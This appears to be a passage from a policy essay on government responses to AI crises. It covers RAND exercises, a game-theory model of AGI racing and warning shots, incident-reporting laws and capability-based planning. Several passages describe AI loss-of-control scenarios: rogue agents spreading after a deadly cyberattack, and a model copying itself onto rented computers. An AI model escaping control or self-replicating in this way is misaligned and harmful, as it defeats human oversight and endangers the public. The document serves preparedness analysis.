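An escape also tends to look like a company's failure rather than an agency's. But the NSA's director now classifies the models that are best at hacking, so if one that the agency had overlooked later escaped, that could count as a government failure.

In RAND's most relevant exercise, players first learn that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it and are still spreading. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise with about 50 participants, roughly a third of them current or former officials.

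The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help at once to secure networks and stop it from spreading.

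A government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players looked for measures that would help in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. They found they had no plan for identifying infected systems and shutting them down, and doubted that the government could do it. In all four runs, they wanted a private channel to China for this kind of emergency.

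The participants asked for new capabilities and plans rather than a new department, but RAND had designed the exercise to produce requests for capabilities and plans. A two-hour game also leaves out the fights over budgets and jurisdiction that delayed the real reorganizations. The exercise is therefore better evidence of the gaps in officials' knowledge during the first week than of what they would build within a year.

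### Secret findings and slow change

A secret finding about AI could lead to quick action, as the MAUD Report did in 1941, if the leader trusted the experts and already controlled the necessary funds. A modern president would probably depend on a company for the finding, and officials would want their own expert to check it.

Such an event would also be hard to keep secret. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the government came close to this kind of event, and the *New York Times* soon covered the NSA's request for a pause.

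If change is gradual, officials may never face a day when they have to act. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. People could get used to them, and each agency could keep treating the incidents it handles as routine, as separate offices did with terrorist attacks before 2001.

Jones and Baumgartner's theory suggests that a period of inaction could end abruptly. Suppose that new problems add 3 points of pressure each year and officials act only when the total passes 10. For three years they do almost nothing. In the fourth, the total reaches 12 and they respond to all the accumulated problems at once, though the minor incident that came last would look like the cause.

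### Would a warning shot slow a race?

In writing on AI risk, a warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but not so serious that it prevents a response. Many people hope such an incident would persuade governments and companies to slow down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would do so only if it also changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose.

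His model has two players racing to deploy AGI. The one that deploys is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Their payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AGI, S is the follower's share of it, and I is the leader's investment. π is the probability that the AGI is safe, and D is each player's loss in a disaster. A global disaster would hurt both players equally, so the expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels when a player subtracts one payoff from the other.

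The next table uses invented numbers. V is 100, I is 10, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, and the follower gets nothing.

| | D = 50 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 80 − 10 − 10 = 60 | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 |
| Follower's payoff | −10 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |
| Value of V above which leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Value of V above which the leader expects a gain | 25 | 262.5 |

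Making the disaster 20 times as severe does not change the advantage of leading. With D at 1,000, a player expects to lose 130 by deploying but deploys anyway, because following would be worse. Tan calls the range in which this happens, here from 12.5 to 262.5, the "suicide region". It grows as disaster becomes more severe. A warning shot that only convinced both players that D was higher would not stop either from deploying.

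The algebra is sound, but the result depends on comparing deploying first only with letting the rival deploy, which leaves out the possibility that both hold back. Suppose both get zero if neither deploys, and a player who waits expects the rival to deploy with probability q. At a D of 1,000, waiting is worth −200q on average, which is better than the −130 from deploying first whenever q is below 65 per cent. If D rises to 10,000, waiting is better whenever q is below 96.5 per cent. Under these assumptions, greater danger does encourage restraint, unless each side is almost certain that the other will deploy.

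A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race in which the rival's acceleration is already the default. They therefore disagree about whether a warning shot could make each side believe that the other might stop. Inspections that both sides trusted would help by lowering q.

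The cancellation also requires both players to be equally safe. If the rival's AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the follower's expected payoff is −100, so letting the rival win is better than leading. If the chance is only 70 per cent, the follower's expected payoff is −300, and the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium and cites Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as people who have justified competing by saying they care more about safety. A warning shot caused by a rival could therefore speed up the race.

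Another assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower received half the value, leading would have no advantage. Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading American models in 2026, so being first has not yet shut out competitors. AGI might be different, but nobody can show that in advance.

A warning shot could also lower people's estimate of π, the chance of safety. If that estimate fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the advantage of leading would drop from 70 to 30, which would weaken the incentive to race but not remove it.

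Tan thinks a warning shot could still help if it led governments either to make developers post a deposit that they would lose by deploying an AGI without a safety certificate, or to guarantee the follower a share of the gains. In the example with D at 1,000, making the leader as cautious as society would want requires a deposit of 2,000, which is 20 times the AGI's value, or a follower's share of about 49 per cent. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

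### Preparing before the event

Nearly all the rapid reorganizations drew on parts or principles that existed before the shock. Several groups are now trying to prepare plans for AI in advance. In testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND urged a Senate subcommittee to prepare plans for a loss of control over AI and for a Chinese technological surprise.

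Incident reporting is the most advanced of these efforts. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. The European Union's reporting duty for serious incidents took effect in August 2026. These laws could help officials learn of an event sooner. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a report helps only if the office receiving it can work out what happened and contain the damage.

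*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France found that they needed an emergency plan that assigned responsibilities. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that their government had backed the wrong project.

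*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher propose a much larger precaution, an "Off Switch" made up of the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They believe AI will probably cause human extinction on its present course, which many experts dispute, but they argue that even sceptics should want the ability to stop. So far their proposal is a list of about 400 research questions, not a plan ready for a president to approve.

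Capability-based planning starts with what a government must be able to do, so it does not need a forecast of the most likely crisis. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask now who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers' owner to shut them down.

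Their method has three steps:

- Collect deliberately varied scenarios, such as intended and unintended harms, for loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.
- Rate each government capability in each scenario. Raters ask whether it applies, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it, then score how well it works and what harm it might do.
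- Choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule, for example, favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm.

The variety matters because planners tend to prepare for the last disaster. The US government used 15 scenarios for an earlier list of emergency capabilities, and 12 of them involved terrorism. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020 but was unprepared for a virus that people spread without symptoms.

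In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the results are only suggestive. Getting institutions to act together ranked near the top under most ranking rules. When the team counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, it fell sharply, and containing deployed AI systems rose to first place. The easiest proposal is to choose a lead agency for each type of crisis in advance. That would not shift much authority by itself, but it would settle one of the disputes that slowed earlier reorganizations.

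### If the shock comes too late

AI may improve too quickly for a government that waits for a shock. Anthropic reported that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. Using estimates from past progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all such work, the pace of improvement could increase tenfold within about 18 months, provided that nothing else slowed it.

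At that pace, the 126 days between Sputnik and ARPA would bring about three and a half years of progress at today's rate, and the 298 days between Sputnik and the Space Act would bring about eight. Shortages of computing power or the time needed to train models could prevent such an acceleration, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They still conclude that governments must prepare in advance, partly because companies use their newest models internally before outsiders see them.

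A prepared government can act much faster than NASA's planners did. Congress passed the First War Powers Act 11 days after Pearl Harbor, and Operation Warp Speed took nine weeks to organize because the money, contracts and research networks were already in place. But preparation for AI has hardly begun. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the raters thought that officials could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in time, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. The objection that reorganizing after the event would be too late is therefore strong for an AI escape that nobody can reverse, but weaker for attacks and smaller escapes, which would leave a working government and time to prepare for the next one.

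### If the shock leads to racing or overreach

A shock could also make governments build dangerous systems faster. The Manhattan Project raced against a German bomb programme that never got beyond laboratory research, and the United States kept expanding its missile force after learning that the missile gap did not exist. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) found that races between players were destabilizing in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures. In May 2026 President Trump delayed even an order for voluntary testing because he feared it might hold back the American lead over China.

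The type of event affects whether officials want to compete or cooperate with a rival. A rival's demonstration gives them a competitor to catch, and RAND's players split over whether to race. Rivals share the problem of an escaped model, and in all four runs of the escape exercise the players wanted to work with China once they knew the cause. Before that, many were considering a confrontation, so quick, trustworthy attribution might do more to prevent a race than a general agreement to be careful.

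Any of these events could lead a government to overreach at home. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use that power against every company except a favoured one. A mandate written in an emergency may also last long after the danger has passed. Congress avoided that in December 1941 by making the First War Powers Act expire six months after the war, and lawmakers could put a similar limit on emergency powers over AI.
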